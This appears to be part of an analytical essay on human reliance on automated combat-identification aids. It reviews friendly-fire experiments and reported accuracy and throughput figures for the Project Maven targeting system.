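Whether the soldiers improved on the 60% system depends on why they didn't shoot at some threats, and Kogler could not tell whether they had decided not to or had run out of time. Even with the perfect system, they failed to engage 32 threats, which suggests that time was often the reason. The third row assumes that someone who followed the 60% system on every target would have been too slow equally often. The soldiers were about three percentage points more accurate than that person, but two points less accurate than someone who followed the system and always fired in time.

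The first comparison seems fairer, since nobody in the experiment always fired in time. But the gain is small and comes from only 12 people. The reduction in friendly fire is much clearer. Always obeying the 60% system with perfect timing would have meant shooting 72 friendly silhouettes, but the soldiers shot 38.

Ten of the 12 "unknown" silhouettes in each scenario were threats and two were friendly, so holding fire on an "unknown" raised accuracy only if what the soldier saw was more than five times as probable for a friendly silhouette as for a threat. The scenarios without a system give a rough estimate of this ratio, because they show how often soldiers using only their eyes held fire on each kind of silhouette.

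| Light let through by the goggles | Unaided soldiers' ratio of holding fire, friendly to threat | Friendly "unknowns" the soldiers spared, of 24 | Weight soldiers said they gave to their vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 6.7 | 15 | 60% |
| 10% | 4.0 | 12 | 42% |
| 2% | 2.2 | 7 | 23% |

By this estimate, overruling the 60% system raised accuracy only with the clearest goggles. The soldiers were right to rely less on their eyes as the goggles got darker. If shooting a friend is twice as bad as letting a threat go, the required ratio drops to 2.5, and overruling is also worthwhile with the middle shade.

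The third column assumes that the soldiers never shot at a silhouette the system had identified as friendly. That fits the data, since no soldier shot more than two friendly silhouettes in any scenario with this system. Some silhouettes may have gone unshot only because the soldier was slow.

### Spotting camouflaged soldiers

In one experiment, college students accepted bad advice at a higher rate than they rejected good advice. Dzindolet and colleagues (2001), in *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*, showed 91 students 226 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, an army base in Oklahoma, and asked them whether each slide contained a camouflaged soldier. Some students worked alone, and others had an aid that was right about 90%, 75% or 60% of the time.

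Dzindolet and colleagues call relying on the aid too much misuse and relying on it too little disuse. Averaged over the three aids, the rate of misuse was 27% and the rate of disuse was 13%. If the first figure is a share of the aid's wrong answers and the second a share of its right answers, disuse would still cause more errors than misuse with the best aid, which was right 90% of the time. Over 226 slides, that aid would be wrong about 23 times and right about 203 times. At these rates, the students would accept about six wrong answers and reject about 26 right ones.

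On the same reading, the correct-override rate *r* is 73% and the false-override rate *f* is 13%, so overriding helps when the aid is less than about 85% accurate. Students would be right 81% of the time with the 60% aid, 84% with the 75% aid, and 86% with the 90% aid. Those with the 90% aid would therefore have done better to accept every answer. These are estimates, because the rates for each aid may have differed from the average. We also can't tell from them whether the students with the weaker aids did better than they would have done alone.

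### Friends on a map

Two Canadian experiments tested almost perfect aids and then made one of the aids unreliable. Bryant and Smith (2011), in *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, built a simulation from a commercial shooting game. In each experiment, 24 civilian volunteers guarded a checkpoint while figures walked past one at a time. Friends and enemies differed in uniform, weapon, way of walking and whether they were aiming a rifle.

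In the first experiment, the volunteers used no aid, a light on the rifle that turned blue when they queried a friend, or a handheld map that showed friendly soldiers as blue dots. Such maps, called blue-force tracking, combine satellite positions that friendly units transmit. Both aids raised the share of enemies the volunteers shot and lowered the share of friends they shot. The two aids did not differ significantly in either respect.

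The rifle light never failed, and there were no civilians in the simulation, so someone who shot whenever the light stayed dark, and only then, would have identified every figure correctly. The volunteers' own judgment could not improve on that, and following the light would have prevented any shooting of a friend while they were using it. Bryant and Smith give the hit and false-alarm rates only as charts, so the volunteers' exact error rates can't be determined.

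In the second experiment, the map lagged ten seconds behind events in two of four sessions. The volunteers still shot more than 90% of the enemies, but they shot significantly more friends. In one of the lagged sessions, Bryant and Smith had warned them about the delay, but the warning made no detectable difference. The dots on the map showed where friends had been ten seconds earlier, so when a friend had moved, the map seemed to show that the figure in view was not a friend.

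These volunteers may have relied too much on the lagged map, whereas those in the dot experiments gave their aid too little weight. Every session included a map, so we don't know whether the volunteers would have done better without the lagged one. The published results also don't show how many friends someone would have shot by following the lagged map every time, which depends on how far each figure had moved.

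An earlier simulation suggests that friendly-fire errors can also change because people shift their criterion for shooting. In *Impact of Uncertain Cues on Combat Identification Judgments* (Bryant and Smith, 2009), some friends and enemies had unusual features or behaviour. This didn't make the volunteers significantly worse at telling the two apart, but they became much more reluctant to shoot when friends had uncertain features, and slightly more willing to shoot when enemies did.

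### Marking tanks that are really houses

False markings can do more damage than missing ones. In *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks*, Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues (2018) asked 140 students and online workers to click on every tank in computer-generated grassland. An aid placed icons over possible tanks. Its only errors were missing tanks for one group and marking houses for the other. The aid's reliability varied from 25% to 100%.

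Icons on houses made people worse at finding tanks than they were without the aid, even when there were only a few, but missing icons never did. This is surprising because every real tank also had an icon in the group that saw icons on houses. At 85% reliability, someone in that group who clicked on every icon would have found all 30 tanks and wrongly clicked on six houses. Instead, people missed some tanks that the aid had correctly marked.

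Monfort and colleagues suggest that the false icons distracted people or led them to give up early, since people spent less time searching as false icons became more common. Another possible cause is the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss more targets when targets are rare, because more false icons meant fewer tanks. At 25% reliability, the group with false icons saw 27 marked houses and nine tanks, while the other group saw 36 tanks.

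People trusted the two kinds of aid about equally, although false icons harmed their performance much more. Their trust was a poor guide to how much the aid was helping them. False icons also did more harm when targets were far away and people had the least evidence of their own for overruling the aid.

### Which conditions the experiments met

The table shows which of the three conditions for improving on a classifier each experiment met.

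| Experiment | Different errors | Trustworthy confidence | Private information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kogler, 60% system | Yes, because the system's failures were set in advance | Partly, since soldiers relied less on their eyes in the dark | Yes, the camouflage pattern |
| Dzindolet and colleagues | Apparently, if students were right on 73% of the aid's errors | Not reported | None beyond the slide |
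| Bryant and Smith, rifle light | The light made no errors | Not needed | Uniforms and behaviour, but the light was already perfect |
| Bryant and Smith, lagged map | Yes, because the map's errors came from the delay | Doubtful, since the warning made no difference | Yes, the figure's present position and appearance |
| Monfort and colleagues | Less so for distant targets | No, since trust did not follow performance | None beyond the scene |

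Kogler's soldiers came closest to meeting all three conditions, and the evidence that people improved on their aid is also best for them. The results with the lagged map show that private information isn't enough. The volunteers could see uniforms that the map didn't show, but they still shot more friends when the map was out of date.

Telling people how reliable an aid is may help them decide when to overrule it. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, found that people relied on such an aid more appropriately when they were told its reliability. Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011), in *Beyond Identity*, tested displays that showed the aid's reliability along with the target's identity. This information helps people compare their own evidence with the aid's. But people who rely on an aid more appropriately don't necessarily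 do better than the aid alone.

### Project Maven

Project Maven, the US military's best-known targeting software, was at first less accurate than its users. It began in 2017 as an effort to find objects in drone video, and its algorithms later searched satellite images too. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) reproduces the opening of a Bloomberg story about a 2020 exercise in which an algorithm picked out a decommissioned tank, soldiers confirmed that it was right, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher.

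The accuracy figures also come from Bloomberg's reporting. According to Nordot's account of it, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while the algorithm did so about 60% of the time, and 30% in snow. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI, repeats the first two figures and adds that the training data emphasised deserts. These accounts all rely on the same original story, so they don't confirm one another.

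If these were accuracies on a yes-or-no question and the errors were independent, the soldier would be right in 78% of disagreements with the aid. Soldiers should then usually follow their own judgment, and the team would have to be right more than 84% of the time to be more accurate than both the soldier alone and the aid alone.

However, the figures probably describe the share of tanks that the soldiers and the algorithm each found or named correctly, rather than yes-or-no accuracy. An algorithm that answered yes-or-no questions correctly only 30% of the time would be worse than a coin toss, and reversing its answers would score 70%. If the figures are shares of tanks, they leave out how often each mistook something else for a tank. Without that number, or any result for soldiers and the algorithm working together, we can't tell what following the algorithm would have scored or whether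 the soldiers' overrides helped.

Other figures for Maven vary widely. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports an accuracy of about 80% on people, vehicles and buildings a week after the first combat trials began. But more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong, according to Lawfare's review of a 2026 book by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson. Even so, during one American raid an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. The algorithm was less accurate than the screeners, but it made different errors.

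The algorithms' accuracy also depended on where the military used them. *Point, click, destroy*, another review of the book, reports that the models' success rate fell from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where people stood out less against green jungle. The models also struggled with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. An operator who had learned in Afghanistan when to trust such a model would have had to relearn this elsewhere.

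Engineers can sometimes fix these weaknesses quickly. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says that the early algorithms were not adapted to Ukraine's snow or to tanks, and that the military retrained them overnight using new satellite images. The 60% and 30% figures are therefore a poor guide to what Maven can do now. Manson also says that automatic target recognition on autonomous drones has not succeeded, and that the public needs concrete examples of where the algorithms are and aren't reliable.

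The newer numbers measure speed. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran. GZERO Media (2026) reports that adding language models raised the system's capacity from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000, or one every 17 seconds. Many people can review targets at the same time, so each decision can take longer than 17 seconds. But GZERO Media also reports Manson's warning that the ability to verify or cross-check is eroding. A person with less time to look at a target would have weaker evidence of their own, and so would have good reason to overrule the system less often, even if it had not become more accurate.

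### Soldiers who don't know how reliable the aid is

Kogler's soldiers knew how reliable their system was, and every scenario contained the same mixture of friends and threats. Soldiers need to know both the reliability and the mixture to work out how likely an "unknown" target is to be friendly, and in combat they may know neither. On the range, 17% of the silhouettes that the 60% system called "unknown" were friendly. Suppose the same soldiers joined a coalition force, two thirds of the people they met were friendly, and only 30% of those friends had working transponders. Then 58% of "unknown" targets would be friendly, and a soldier who kept shooting at most of them would kill more friends than enemies. None of these experiments tested whether soldiers would notice such a change in time.

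How people behave in a simulation also depends on what the experimenters tell them. In pilot studies, Bryant and Smith's volunteers were so worried about shooting friends that they became too cautious, so the final instructions said that the enemy was planning to attack an orphanage. Soldiers under fire have stronger reasons both to shoot and to hold back, which no instruction can reproduce. Bryant and Smith expected weather and stress to change many of their results.

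None of these experiments included an enemy who tried to deceive the participants, either. The silhouettes on Kogler's range always wore the right camouflage, so soldiers who could see it had accurate information that the system lacked. The system would still label an enemy in a captured uniform "unknown", but the enemy would look friendly to the soldier, who would have good reason to overrule the system and would be wrong.
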